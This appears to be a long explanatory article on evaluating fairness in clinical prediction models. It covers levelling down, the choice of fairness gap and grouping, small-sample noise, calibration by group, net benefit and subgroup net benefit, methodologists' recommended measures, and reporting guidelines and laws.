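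Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, measured how much the threshold matters relative to other design decisions. They used US census data to predict which people on low incomes had public health insurance, and built a model for each of the 61,440 combinations of nine decisions. The equalized odds gap between racial groups ranged from 0 to 1 and was only weakly correlated with accuracy (0.19). The choice of threshold explained 8% of the variation in the gap on its own, and another 31% in combination with the method of splitting the data into training and test sets. A threshold based on a 10% quantile of the scores gave the smallest average gap under most ways of splitting the data, but the largest under one of them.

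### Levelling down

A gap can also shrink because a model gets worse for the group it served better. Critics call this levelling down. The name comes from an objection to egalitarianism in political philosophy: if equality were valuable in itself, harming the better-off would be an improvement in one respect, even if nobody gained. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) develops this criticism for fairness methods, building on earlier work on computer vision.

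The shifted-score example shows the problem. A hospital can eliminate both gaps by using a separate threshold for each group, and it can do so in many ways:

| Threshold in A | Threshold in B | Sick missed in each group | False positive rate in each group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 31% | 16% | 0 |
| 1.25 | 0.75 | 40% | 11% | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 50% | 7% | 0 |

A results table would show the same AUROC, AUPRC and gap for all three options. If 1.0 was already the right threshold for group A, the first option fixes the problem and the last is levelling down. Compared with the original model, the last option finds no more sick patients in group B and misses an extra 19% of those in group A.

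Mittelstadt and colleagues describe how this could happen in lung cancer screening with a model that underestimates Black patients' risk. A developer first takes the Black patients whose "low risk" labels are least certain and relabels them "high risk". This finds more cancers but raises more false alarms, so the developer stops when the loss of accuracy becomes unacceptable. If sensitivity is still higher for white patients, the developer can close the remaining gap by relabelling some of them "low risk". This second step helps no Black patients, and some white patients with cancer lose their follow-up.

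Standard methods for equalizing sensitivity tend to raise it in one group and lower it in the other. The requirement doesn't specify what the sensitivity should be, so the software looks for the most accurate model with equal sensitivity in both groups. Changing uncertain predictions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have some, so the most accurate solution usually changes predictions in both.

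Mittelstadt and colleagues ran introductory examples from two widely used fairness toolkits, on income and credit data, and found levelling down in both. They also cite a study in which most fairness methods for computer vision lowered average sensitivity in every group. The toolkit examples aren't clinical and don't show how often levelling down happens in medicine, but they show that it can happen with ordinary use of the software. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept the gap as a warning sign but object to using it to choose which model to deploy.

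In a simulation in *KAISEN*, choosing separate thresholds for patients with different insurance reduced the equalized odds gap in all 48 runs, from an average of 0.509 to 0.224. AUROC barely changed, from 0.796 to 0.799. The method required only that accuracy stay at or above 96% of its original value. These figures can't show whether the worse-served patients gained or the better-served ones lost.

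*Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* uses a rule, set in advance, to guard against levelling down. A method that reduces the AUROC gap counts as an improvement only if overall performance falls by no more than a fixed margin. Several of the models with the smallest gaps failed this test. The clearest case was a simulated quantum neural network for skin images, trained so that its internal features would reveal less about skin type. Its gap was small, but it had become worse at telling malignant lesions from benign ones.

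### When the worst models look fairest

A model that assigns random scores is useless but has no fairness gap. Every patient, sick or healthy, has the same chance of being flagged in every group, so each error rate is the same across groups, and AUROC is 0.5 in all of them.

Restrepo and colleagues' results come close to this. Their main table has columns for AUROC, AUPRC and a fairness score, where a higher score means smaller gaps between age and sex groups. These are five of its eight overall rows:

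| Type of model | AUROC | AUPRC | Fairness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| General image models with a trained classifier | 0.828 | 0.617 | 0.899 |
| General image-text models with a trained classifier | 0.829 | 0.614 | 0.923 |
| General image-text models without task training | 0.549 | 0.303 | 0.934 |
| Medical multimodal language models | 0.803 | 0.642 | 0.939 |
| General multimodal language models | 0.658 | 0.423 | 0.950 |

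The models with the highest fairness score had an AUROC of 0.658 and an accuracy of 58%. The image-text models without task training ranked patients only slightly better than chance, yet they scored higher on fairness than the general image models. For glaucoma, their AUROC was 0.488, worse than chance, and their fairness score was 0.921, compared with 0.742 and 0.872 for the general image models.

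Across all their models, Restrepo and colleagues found that gaps in error rates tended to grow as AUROC rose. They conclude that choosing a model with a high AUROC can make predictions less equitable across demographic groups. That may be true, but some of the correlation probably arises because near-random models have little room for unequal performance. A low fairness score for a good model doesn't show that any group would be better off with a bad one.

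The columns also describe different patients. Only three of the benchmark's ten datasets record age and sex, so the fairness score comes from those three, while AUROC and AUPRC are averages over all the datasets available for each task.

### What a single gap leaves out

When the groups have equal size and prevalence, a model that scores group B 0.5 too low has the same overall AUROC and AUPRC as one that scores it 0.5 too high. The fairness gap may also be the same if it is reported without a sign. At a threshold of 1.5, both models have an unsigned sensitivity gap of 19 points, so their rows in the table would be identical. Both miss 50% of the sick patients in group A, but the first misses 69% of those in group B and the second misses 31%.

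With more than two groups, a gap defined as the highest value minus the lowest also leaves out every group in between. The gap is 20 percentage points whether sensitivity in four groups is 85%, 84%, 83% and 65%, or 85%, 65%, 65% and 65%.

The measure behind the gap matters just as much. An AUPRC gap partly reflects prevalence, and an AUROC gap can't detect a shift in one group's scores. On PadChest, the new training method of Moroianu and colleagues raised their "fairness gap", which compares AUROC, from 0.295 to 0.315 between groups defined by sex and age. The confidence intervals overlap, so the increase may be chance. Meanwhile, the underdiagnosis gap fell from 0.603 to 0.490. A reader who saw only the "fairness gap" would think the new method was no better or slightly worse for equity, although it had cut the difference in missed disease by 11 percentage points. (The remaining difference,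 49 points, is still enormous.)

The choice of gap can also change which model looks best. For groups defined by sex and age, Moroianu and colleagues' new method produced the smallest AUROC gap on three of four datasets, but models trained only on synthetic images had the smallest underdiagnosis gaps. *KAISEN* found a similar conflict between calibration and error rates. Recalibrating the scores separately for each insurance group improved calibration in 33 of 48 runs but reduced the equalized odds gap in only 19.

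Averaging AUROC across diagnoses can hide gaps between groups. Moroianu and colleagues average AUROC over many diagnoses within each group before they compare groups. Suppose a model's AUROC for pneumonia is 0.90 in men and 0.80 in women, and its AUROC for fluid around the lungs is 0.80 in men and 0.90 in women. The average is 0.85 for both sexes, so the gap between the averages is zero, although each diagnosis has a gap of 0.10. Averaging also gives a collapsed lung the same weight as a harmless finding.

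Averaging across datasets can also hide an increase in the fairness gap. In Moroianu and colleagues' results, the gap fell by 16.0% on average, but that figure combines reductions of 25.5%, 25.4% and 20.0% on three datasets with a 6.8% increase on PadChest.

### Choosing the measure after seeing the results

Dozens of fairness metrics are in use, so a researcher can calculate several gaps and report the most flattering one. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) distinguishes trying different metrics from keeping one metric and trying many ways of dividing people into groups.

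Trying many groupings is a form of p-hacking, which means running tests until one gives the desired result. If someone tests a fair model on 20 unrelated characteristics at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant gap is 64%. Trying many groupings can therefore make a fair model look biased, and it can also make a biased model look fair. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob agree on a measure, inspect the data, and each find characteristics for which the algorithm seems biased against them.

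Simson and colleagues showed that a researcher can get almost any fairness gap from the same model and measure by changing how the model is tested. They tested each model in 28 ways. Some tests compared white people with everyone else, while others took the largest difference among nine racial categories. The tests also varied in whether they included certain small categories, and whether they used everyone or a subset, such as one region or US citizens only. For 94.5% of the models, the equalized odds gap varied by at least 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1. One model with typical variation had a gap of 0.638 in the main analysis and 0 in another.

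Much of this variation is probably noise. The smallest racial category made up only 0.01% of the data. If a category contains only one person with public insurance, the sensitivity for that subgroup can only be 0% or 100%, which is enough to create a gap close to 1. The study is better evidence that the gap is unstable when groups are tiny than that most models hide severe discrimination. It still shows that a reported gap means little unless the paper explains how the researchers defined the groups and chose the test data.

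Simson and colleagues propose multiverse analysis as a remedy, a method psychologists developed in response to results that others couldn't reproduce. The researcher lists the reasonable options at each step, runs every combination and reports the range of results. This can take a lot of computation, but in their study a random 1% of the combinations was enough to identify the most influential decisions. The method doesn't show which options are right, and a researcher can still leave inconvenient ones off the list.

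### Gaps that arise by chance

Even an honestly chosen gap includes sampling error. Sensitivity is calculated only from patients who had the outcome, so the estimate may be very imprecise even in a group of hundreds. For the Black women without Medicare in the intensive care study, the sensitivity of 40% came from only five deaths. Its 95% Wilson interval, a confidence interval that works reasonably well for small samples, runs from 12% to 77%.

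Subtracting the lowest group value from the highest makes the problem worse, because it selects the groups with the luckiest and unluckiest results. Suppose a model's true sensitivity is 80% in every group, and each of *k* groups has *n* sick patients. The expected gap is about

$$d_k\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{n}},$$

where *d<sub>k</sub>* is the average difference between the highest and lowest of *k* random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.13 for two groups, 2.33 for five and 3.08 for ten. The true gap is zero throughout this table:

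| Sick patients per group | Expected gap, 2 groups | Expected gap, 5 groups | Expected gap, 10 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 points | 13 points | 17 points |
| 200 | 3 points | 7 points | 9 points |
| 1,000 | 1 point | 3 points | 4 points |

A study that compares ten ethnic groups will tend to report a larger fairness gap than one that compares two sexes, even if both models are perfectly fair, so comparing gaps between papers is unreliable. Comparing two models on the same patients is safer, because patients who are hard to diagnose tend to lower sensitivity for both.

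Some studies set a very low minimum group size. Restrepo and colleagues include groups with as few as ten people. If three people in a group of ten are sick, sensitivity can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

Besides chance, a change in the mix of patients can widen a gap that was small in the test data. Jain and colleagues point out that a model chosen because it discriminates less against patient groups in a fixed population may discriminate more once it is in use.

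### Gaps that a study is too small to detect

Chance can also hide a real gap. In July 2026, *KAISEN* reported simulations of how often a statistical test would detect a true equalized odds gap of 5 percentage points:

| Patients per group | Chance of detecting the gap |
|---|---|
| 500 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 15% |
| 2,000 | 26% |
| 4,000 | 45% |
| 8,000 | 73% |
| 12,000 | 88% |

Researchers usually aim for at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between groups. The paper estimates that this requires roughly 8,000 patients per group, but its results imply about 9,500. Few clinical test sets have that many patients in every group. These numbers include healthy patients, so a study of a rarer disease would need more.

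The researchers then audited models for 16 simulated diseases, with 12,000 patients per disease and 15 characteristics, from race and age to housing. For each characteristic, they calculated the smallest gap that the audit could reliably detect:

$$\text{smallest detectable gap} = 2.8\sqrt{\frac{2\times 0.3\times 0.7}{n}}.$$

Here *n* is the number of sick patients in the smallest group, 0.3 is an assumed sensitivity, and 2.8 corresponds to an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level. The table shows some of the results, averaged over the diseases:

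| Characteristic | Sick patients in smallest group | Measured gap | Smallest detectable gap | Diseases with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 149 | 0.034 | 0.15 | 0 of 16 |
| Age | 30 | 0.113 | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |
| Food security | 123 | 0.185 | 0.16 | 16 of 16 |
| Race | 9 | 0.274 | 0.60 | 11 of 16 |
| Race and insurance combined | 3 | 0.703 | 1.02 | not tested |

The age gap wasn't significant for any disease, but the audit could reliably detect only gaps about three times as large, so this doesn't show that the models treated age groups equally. Race had a larger measured gap than food security but was significant for fewer diseases, because the smallest racial group had only nine sick patients. Race and insurance combined had the largest measured gap in the audit, but it was also among the least certain, because the smallest detectable gap was larger than 1, the maximum possible.

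The smallest detectable gap is only a rough guide. The gap for race was below it but still significant for most diseases, probably because the formula considers only the smallest group, while the test can also detect differences between larger ones. However, the ratio of each gap to the smallest detectable gap predicted which characteristics would have significant gaps much better than the gap alone did (rank correlation 0.78 versus 0.56).

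All the patients were simulated, so the sizes of these gaps can't be assumed to hold in real clinics. Small groups cause the same problem in real data, because it comes from the number of sick patients rather than the simulation method.

An audit can also miss a real disparity because it tests the wrong inputs. *KAISEN* includes a diagnostic test that alters the inputs thought to stand in for group membership and measures how much the predictions change. In 48 runs where the model was the source of a real disparity, the researchers deliberately gave the test irrelevant inputs to alter. The test found no material disparity in 36 runs, and in the other 12 it wrongly attributed the disparity to errors in the recorded outcomes. Nothing in its output indicated that it had failed.

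### Searching the data for affected groups

Most fairness tables compare only the groups that researchers thought of in advance. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, propose an "unfairness tree" that searches for groups in which a model performs differently. For each characteristic, such as age, it compares how the observed cases and the predicted risk are distributed:

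$$T=\max_z\left|\frac{\text{cases at age } z \text{ or below}}{\text{all cases}}-\frac{\text{predicted risk at age } z \text{ or below}}{\text{total predicted risk}}\right|.$$

If patients aged 50 or under account for 30% of deaths but only 20% of the total predicted risk, *T* is at least 0.10. The method shuffles the data 500 times to estimate how large *T* would be by chance. It then splits the patients on the characteristic with the strongest evidence of a difference and repeats the search within each part. It stops when no characteristic is significant after correction for multiple tests, or after five levels of splits. Because *T* compares shares of a total, the tree can't detect a model that underestimates everyone's risk by the same proportion.

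If a high score leads to effective treatment, fewer patients die and the model appears to have overestimated their risk. Neher and Wolfson therefore estimate what would have happened without the treatment, but this works only if the data include the factors that influenced who was treated.

In simulations with 1,000 patients, the tree found a difference 4.8% of the time when none existed, close to the intended 5%. It detected severe miscalibration 94% of the time. It identified the characteristics responsible in 92% of simulations with severe miscalibration, but only 6% of those with slight miscalibration.

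Neher and Wolfson also applied the method to six models that predict death within 30 days of a heart attack, using data from 30,510 patients in an early 1990s trial. The models had similar discrimination, roughly 0.78 to 0.82, and were generally well calibrated overall. But the tree found groups whose risk the models substantially over- or underestimated. One of the more detailed models underestimated risk for 5,013 patients outside the US who had no earlier cardiovascular disease and a longer time to relief. It overestimated risk for 5,993 US patients with less severe heart failure and heart attacks in certain locations. Most of the groups were defined by three or more characteristics, so a table with separate gaps for age and sex would probably have missed them.

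The groups also depended on the measure. Age, sex, blood pressure and severity of heart failure mattered for calibration, sensitivity and precision, but the other characteristics differed between measures. Neher and Wolfson tested the method's false positive rate only for calibration, so its results for sensitivity and precision are less certain.

Searching many groups also tends to exaggerate the differences found. Neher and Wolfson therefore call their estimates exploratory, and they checked them on patients they had set aside. Many of the patterns appeared again in those patients, particularly in groups of at least 50.

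## What should be measured and reported instead?

For each patient group, a study should report whether the predicted risks are accurate and whether acting on them does more good than harm at the threshold clinicians will use. It should also give sensitivity and the false positive rate. Equalizing those rates across groups is usually a poor goal for a model, although many fairness studies adopt it.

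### Start from the decision

The threshold should depend on what happens to patients after the model flags them, but several of the clinical studies chose it with Youden's J. Van Calster and colleagues object that this treats sensitivity and specificity as equally important, which is almost never true in medicine. For example, the hospital readmission model's threshold of 22.85% implies that a hospital would accept up to 3.4 false alarms for each correctly predicted readmission, whether a flag leads to a phone call or a week of home nursing.

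Evidence about the treatment gives a better basis for choosing a threshold. US guidelines from 2019 recommend that doctors consider statins, which lower cholesterol, for people whose ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke is at least 7.5%. *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Xu and colleagues, 2022) estimates that moderate doses reduce that risk by 27.5%. For someone at 7.5%, the reduction is 2.1 percentage points, so about 48 people at that risk would need to take statins for ten years to prevent one heart attack or stroke. A doctor who uses 7.5% as the threshold therefore assumes that ten years of side effects and inconvenience are about as bad as a 2.1-point increase in risk.

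In general, if treatment removes a fraction *r* of a patient's risk, and its burden is as bad as an added risk *h* of the outcome, treatment is worthwhile above

$$t = \frac{h}{r}.$$

A difference in how well the treatment works is a reason to give two groups different thresholds, but a difference in prevalence isn't, because prevalence doesn't appear in this formula. If statins reduced risk by only 20% in one group, with the same burden, that group's threshold would be 10.3%.

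A study also needs to state who acts on the flag and what they do, because that can determine which group an error gap harms, as in the opioid study.

### Calibration in each group

A calibration plot shows the observed frequency of the outcome at each level of predicted risk. Researchers often divide patients into tenths by predicted risk and plot one point for each tenth. Van Calster and colleagues prefer a smooth curve, because patients in the same tenth can have very different scores. Drawing one curve per patient group shows whether a given score means the same risk in every group.

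Summary numbers are less informative. The ratio of observed to expected cases can be exactly 1 even when a model overestimates low risks and underestimates high ones, a pattern Khor and colleagues found among Black patients with colorectal cancer. Significance tests are even worse for comparing groups, since a model can pass simply because a group has few patients.

Miscalibration changes the risk at which a hospital acts for a group. If a share *c*(*s*) of a group's patients with score *s* are sick, a hospital that acts at a score of *t* is acting at a true risk of *c*(*t*). In the shifted-score example, patients in group B have 2.1 times the odds of disease of group A patients with the same score. If the scores are correct for A and the hospital flags everyone with a score of 10% or more, it flags group B patients only once their true risk reaches 19%. The hospital therefore gives less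 weight to illness in group B without having decided to, because it accepts nine false alarms per sick patient found in A but only about four in B.

Researchers measured this effect in heart-risk models trained on data from six US cohort studies, with 25,619 people in total. They compared four groups, defined by sex and by whether a person was Black. One model used standard training, another was the same model recalibrated separately for each group, and a third had a training penalty for differences in error rates. The table shows the observed risk, over all groups, among people with the two scores at which the guidelines recommend different treatment:

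| Model | Observed risk at a score of 7.5% | Observed risk at a score of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.3% | 19.4% |
| Recalibrated by group | 7.6% | 20.0% |
| Trained towards equalized odds | 4.2% | 43.6% |

The penalty brought false positive rates closer together, reducing their standard deviation across the four groups from 9.4 to 5.4 percentage points at the 7.5% threshold. But doctors using this model would offer statins to people whose risk was well below the intended level, and would reserve the most intensive treatment for people with about twice the intended risk. AUROC does not reveal this problem, because it was nearly the same for this model (0.822) and the standard one (0.827).

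Recalibrating by group made the scores more accurate at 7.5% but widened the differences in false negative rates, as expected when groups differ in risk. At 20%, it may have made the scores less accurate for Black men, whose observed risk at that score went from 16.7% to 27.1% (confidence interval about 19% to 40%). The recalibration used only about 2,560 people, few of them at high risk, so a hospital that wants to recalibrate for a small group may need to collect more data first.

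The same study shows why overall calibration isn't enough. At a predicted risk of 7.5%, a published revision of the standard US equations was almost perfectly calibrated for everyone together. But its error at that score varied more between groups than that of the study's own standard model, with a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points compared with 0.4.

### Net benefit

Calibration shows whether a score is accurate, but an accurate score can still be too vague to help anyone. Net benefit measures whether using it leads to better decisions. For *n* patients and a threshold *t*,

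$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n}\times\frac{t}{1-t},$$

where *TP* is the number of sick patients flagged and *FP* the number of healthy patients flagged. The last factor is the harm of a false alarm relative to the benefit of finding a sick patient. At a threshold of 20% it is 0.25, so four false alarms cancel out one sick patient found.

A model is worth using only if its net benefit is higher than that of flagging everyone and that of flagging nobody. Recall the calibrated model for patients with a 10% or 40% risk, which finds 80% of sick patients in group A and 50% in group B. At the 20% threshold its net benefit in A is 200/1,000 − 0.25 × 300/1,000 = 0.125, and in B it is 80/1,000 − 0.25 × 120/1,000 = 0.05. The table compares this with the two default policies and with the two ways of closing the sensitivity gap:

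| Policy | Net benefit in A | Net benefit in B |
|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Flag everyone | 0.0625 | −0.05 |
| Use the model | 0.125 | 0.05 |
| Raise B's sensitivity to 80% | 0.125 | −0.01 |
| Lower A's sensitivity to 50% | 0.078 | 0.05 |

Compared with the best default for each group, the model adds a net benefit of 0.0625 in group A and 0.05 in group B, equivalent to finding 62.5 and 50 more sick patients per 1,000 without any extra false alarms. The gains are similar despite a 30-point gap in sensitivity. Raising group B's sensitivity to match A's would leave B slightly worse off than with no model, because the extra flags would go to patients with a 10% risk.

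Net benefit depends on the threshold, and clinicians may disagree about which threshold to use. A decision curve plots net benefit over the range of thresholds they consider reasonable. In the example, the model flags the same patients at every threshold above 10% and up to 40%. Over that range, its net benefit in group B falls from 0.067 to 0, but in both groups it is never below that of either default policy.

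Miscalibration can make a model harmful. If group B's high-risk patients received scores of 15% instead of 40%, the model would flag none of them and the group would lose its whole gain of 0.05. If the group's low-risk patients received scores of 25%, the model would flag everyone in the group and do worse than flagging nobody.

### Comparing net benefit between groups

Net benefit can't exceed prevalence, so even a perfect model would score 0.25 in group A and 0.16 in group B. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the difference between group A's 0.125 and group B's 0.05 as a fairness gap. Dividing each group's net benefit by its prevalence gives 50% of the maximum in A and 31% in B. Some researchers find that convenient, but others object that prevalence is part of what makes a model useful.

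Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, point out a further problem. Treating nobody has a net benefit of 0 in every group, although it leaves more people ill and untreated in a group with more disease. Their alternative starts from the group's health before anyone uses the model:

$$\text{subgroup net benefit} = 1 - \pi + \lambda \times \text{net benefit}.$$

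Here π is the group's prevalence and λ is the share of the disease's harm that treatment prevents. A group in which nobody is sick scores 1, and a group in which everyone is sick and untreated scores 0.

Suppose treatment prevents half the harm in the two-risk example. Group A rises from 0.75 to 0.8125 and group B from 0.84 to 0.865, so the model narrows the difference between them from 0.09 to about 0.05. Group B is disadvantaged when the groups are compared on sensitivity, but group A is when they are compared on subgroup net benefit, because A has more illness to begin with. Which comparison matters more depends on whether the aim is to treat sick patients equally or to improve the health of the sicker group.

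Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues applied the measure to models that predict type 2 diabetes within five years, using 477,558 people in UK Biobank, a large research database. Patients with a risk of 15% or more would join a programme to change their diet and exercise, which was assumed to prevent 58% of cases. The units are equivalent to people free of diabetes per 10,000:

| Group | No programme | Using a model that includes ethnicity | Gain |
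|---|---|---|---|
| White | 9,801 | 9,808 | 7 |
| Other | 9,679 | 9,690 | 11 |
| Black | 9,572 | 9,597 | 25 |
| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 | 55 |

The group with the most diabetes gained the most. A model without ethnicity as an input underestimated Asian patients' risk, and their benefit was 32 lower (95% confidence interval 16 to 49), a loss of more than half their gain. The researchers also tried putting a random 5% of people into the programme. This was another case of levelling down, because it narrowed the gap between white and Asian patients by 25 only by harming both groups through unnecessary treatment.

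These figures assume a particular threshold and a programme that works equally well for everyone. The people in the data were 94% white, so the estimates for other groups are less precise. Like other measures based on recorded outcomes, subgroup net benefit can't show whether doctors missed diagnoses more often in one group.

### Which measures do methodologists recommend?

Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 performance measures on two criteria. A measure should be "proper", meaning that no wrong set of probabilities can be expected to beat the correct ones. It should also either describe statistical performance alone or weigh the costs of errors explicitly. Seventeen measures met both criteria. They recommend that every study report four things:

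- AUROC
- a calibration plot
- net benefit with a decision curve, or a similar measure of clinical usefulness
- a plot of the risk scores of patients with and without the outcome

They call AUPRC "inadvisable" because it mixes ranking with clinical usefulness without properly weighing how harmful each kind of error is. McDermott and colleagues, however, accept it for some tasks where false alarms are far worse than missed cases.

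Sensitivity and specificity are optional in this scheme, and only if a study reports both. ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, shows why they can mislead. The researchers recalibrated it to correct its underestimation of risk, then tested it again at the 10% threshold on the same women:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Observed cases divided by expected cases | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| AUROC | 0.911 | 0.911 |
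| Sensitivity | 95% | 98% |
| Specificity | 64% | 42% |
| Accuracy | 79% | 69% |
| Net benefit | 0.443 | 0.444 |

Someone who judged the models by accuracy would choose the one with the wrong probabilities. Net benefit hardly changed, because at this threshold the benefit of finding a few extra cancers was about equal to the harm of the many extra operations.

Fairness studies should give more attention to plots of risk scores, drawn separately for each group. In the two-risk example, these plots would show at once that most of group B's patients are at low risk, which explains the sensitivity gap.

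Matos and colleagues went on to appraise the 63 fairness metrics in their review. Only 19 had been designed for health care, and 33 depended on a threshold, which researchers often choose arbitrarily. Just one, subgroup net benefit, measured clinical usefulness. Some of their verdicts were:

| Metric | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Difference in AUROC | Recommended together with a calibration measure |
| Difference in AUPRC | Inadvisable |
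| Cross-group AUROC | Inadvisable until researchers have validated it better |
| Difference in sensitivity or in false positive rate | Use with caution, and report both |
| Equalized odds as a single number | Inadvisable |
| Subgroup net benefit | Recommended where there is a clear clinical rationale |

The review objects to equalized odds mainly because combining two error rates into one number makes it hard to interpret, but accepts the separate rates as description. Pairing AUROC with calibration makes sense because a calibration plot shows shifts in scores that within-group AUROC can't detect. It also makes cross-group AUROC less necessary. The two sets of recommendations aren't independent, since Van Calster and Gary Collins worked on both papers.

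Matos and colleagues add that researchers should ask whether performance is good enough in every group as well as whether it is equal. The difference between AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.80 is the same as between 0.70 and 0.60, but the clinical consequences may be very different. Their review also found that studies rarely report confidence intervals for fairness metrics.

If the recorded outcomes are suspect, the review suggests measures that don't use them. One compares the share of patients flagged in each group, among those with similar clinical needs. This comparison could have shown that the algorithm that predicted health costs was less likely to select Black patients than equally sick white patients. It still requires a trustworthy measure of need.

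### Calibration or equal error rates?

Most research on fairness in clinical AI looks for equal performance. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) examined 467 papers. Of these, 435 compared groups of patients, and 346 of those used performance measures, which include calibration as well as sensitivity and equalized odds. Equal error rates are appealing because they give sick patients the same chance of being identified, whatever their group.

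The best evidence against training models for equality comes from Pfohl and colleagues. They used US insurance claims to predict heart attacks and strokes over ten years in people aged 40 to 75 who had no history of cardiovascular disease and hadn't taken statins. They compared standard training on all patients with methods that penalised differences in AUROC or prediction error between groups, methods that concentrated on whichever group had the worst results, and training a separate model for each group.

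Standard training usually gave the highest AUROC in every group. Some fairness methods were better calibrated for certain groups and therefore had slightly more net benefit there. But once the researchers adjusted the thresholds to correct for miscalibration, none had more net benefit than standard training in any group. The fairness methods helped only by improving calibration, which a developer can do more simply by recalibrating.

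They also penalised departures from equalized odds, increasing the penalty in steps. Under standard training, Black patients had the highest sensitivity and false positive rate and Asian patients the lowest, in line with how common heart disease was in each group. Weak penalties did little harm and improved calibration. Strong penalties brought the groups' error rates close together but reduced net benefit in every group. Most of this loss came from miscalibration, and a smaller part from worse ranking.

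The study covers one disease in one database. It assumes that recorded outcomes are equally accurate in every group, that statins reduce everyone's risk by the same proportion, and that any number of people can have them. These assumptions are reasonable for a cheap drug, but less so for scarce places in a care programme or for a disease that doctors often miss in one group.

UTICalc, a calculator that US doctors use for young children with fever, estimates the risk of a urinary tract infection. If the risk is 2% or more, it recommends taking a urine sample with a catheter, which is uncomfortable. In 2022, its developers removed race as an input and added the child's history of infections and the duration of the fever. Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) found in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* that the new version had a significantly smaller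 sensitivity gap between Black children and others.

It also changed which children were recommended a catheter. Among 112 Black children, 27 gained a recommendation and 7 lost one, while among 180 other children, 8 gained one and 35 lost one. The researchers estimated the value of the expected outcomes on a scale based on what an insurer or family would pay for each course of events. The average was 0.950 for both versions. They conclude that a smaller sensitivity gap didn't make outcomes fairer.

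The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The estimated gap in outcomes between the two groups of children halved, from 0.015 to 0.007. The researchers call the change non-significant (p = 0.44), but it is three times its reported standard deviation. That would normally give a p-value of about 0.002, so one of the figures is probably wrong. Costs may also leave out much of the harm of a painful procedure or a missed infection. The study does show that gaps in sensitivity and outcomes can differ greatly in size.

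Supporters of equal error rates are right that calibration alone is too weak a standard. In the earlier example, doctors order a blood test for only one of two groups. The scores are calibrated in both, yet the model finds no sick patients in the untested group. This difference also appears in net benefit, which at the example's 30% threshold is 0.071 in the tested group and 0 in the untested group. Net benefit has the advantage of helping to identify the remedy, because flagging everyone in the untested group would lower that group's net benefit to −0.071, while ordering the test would raise it to 0.071.

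Equalizing error rates doesn't help when the records are biased, because the measured rates are then wrong too.

### When should groups have different thresholds?

If scores are calibrated in every group and each type of error does the same harm in every group, one threshold gives every group the most net benefit. Separate thresholds would then mean treating patients with the same risk differently. They make sense when treatment works better or does more harm in one group. They can also correct for miscalibration, as in the shifted-score example, but recalibrating the scores is safer because patients and doctors also see the predicted risk.

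Limited capacity is a harder case. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues studied a lung cancer model in 480,488 UK Biobank participants. The recommended threshold of 1.5% for offering a scan selected 4.8% of them. The researchers then supposed that only 3% could be scanned, which meant raising the threshold for at least some people, and tried different thresholds for the most deprived fifth of the population and for everyone else.

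Among the best available combinations, the benefit for the whole population varied by only 0.8 per 10,000 people, while the benefit for the most deprived fifth varied by 4.2. With scans for 1%, the ranges were 0.7 and 2.8. So a health service could favour people in deprived areas while reducing overall health only slightly. Whether it should is a political choice that can't be settled with a fairness metric. It could also avoid the choice by paying for more scans.

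For most clinical models, the evidence favours standard training, recalibration for any group whose scores are wrong, and the same threshold for all groups, chosen to reflect the treatment's benefits and harms. Changing scores or thresholds to close an error gap between groups needs a separate justification.

### What do guidelines and laws require?

TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is the main reporting guideline for clinical prediction models. It has 27 items, and Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues count 11 that recommend developers consider underserved groups. They also cite its advice to focus on groups with known health inequalities, which helps limit the number of comparisons. But Matos and colleagues note that TRIPOD+AI and similar guidelines give little specific guidance on fairness metrics. Researchers can therefore follow the guideline and still choose to report an error gap that makes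 their model look fair.

Laws also leave the choice of measure largely open. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the instructions for a high-risk system to describe its performance for specific groups "when appropriate". A US rule from the same year required developers of certified health record software to give users information about the validity and fairness of the predictive models they supply. In late 2025 the US government proposed dropping that requirement, and the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk systems, so current obligations may differ from the 2024 texts. In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies, including the NHS, to consider how their decisions affect people with protected characteristics, but it doesn't prescribe a performance measure.

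Some fairness metrics are less closely tied to discrimination law than is often assumed. The "four-fifths rule" divides the share of people selected in one group by the share in another, and many researchers treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of unlawful disparate impact in the US. Matos and colleagues point out that failing this rule is neither necessary nor sufficient for disparate impact. They consider a comparison among people with similar legitimate needs closer to EU non-discrimination law.

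### How often do studies publish results by group?

Most published validation studies of commercial AI products for radiology don't report performance by demographic group. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI for radiology* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 545 such studies of 252 products, and only 77 of the studies (14%) did so, according to a summary by OC Academy. Walston said in a statement from Osaka Metropolitan University that reporting is inadequate for estimating bias in subgroups.

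Publishing results by group wouldn't always be enough to compare the groups. AlphaGalileo's *Check for copycat bias in medical AI*, a press release about the review, reports that 67% of the datasets used to test tuberculosis products were at risk of being too small to compare men and women. It adds that results by group have not become more common, despite the demand for them.

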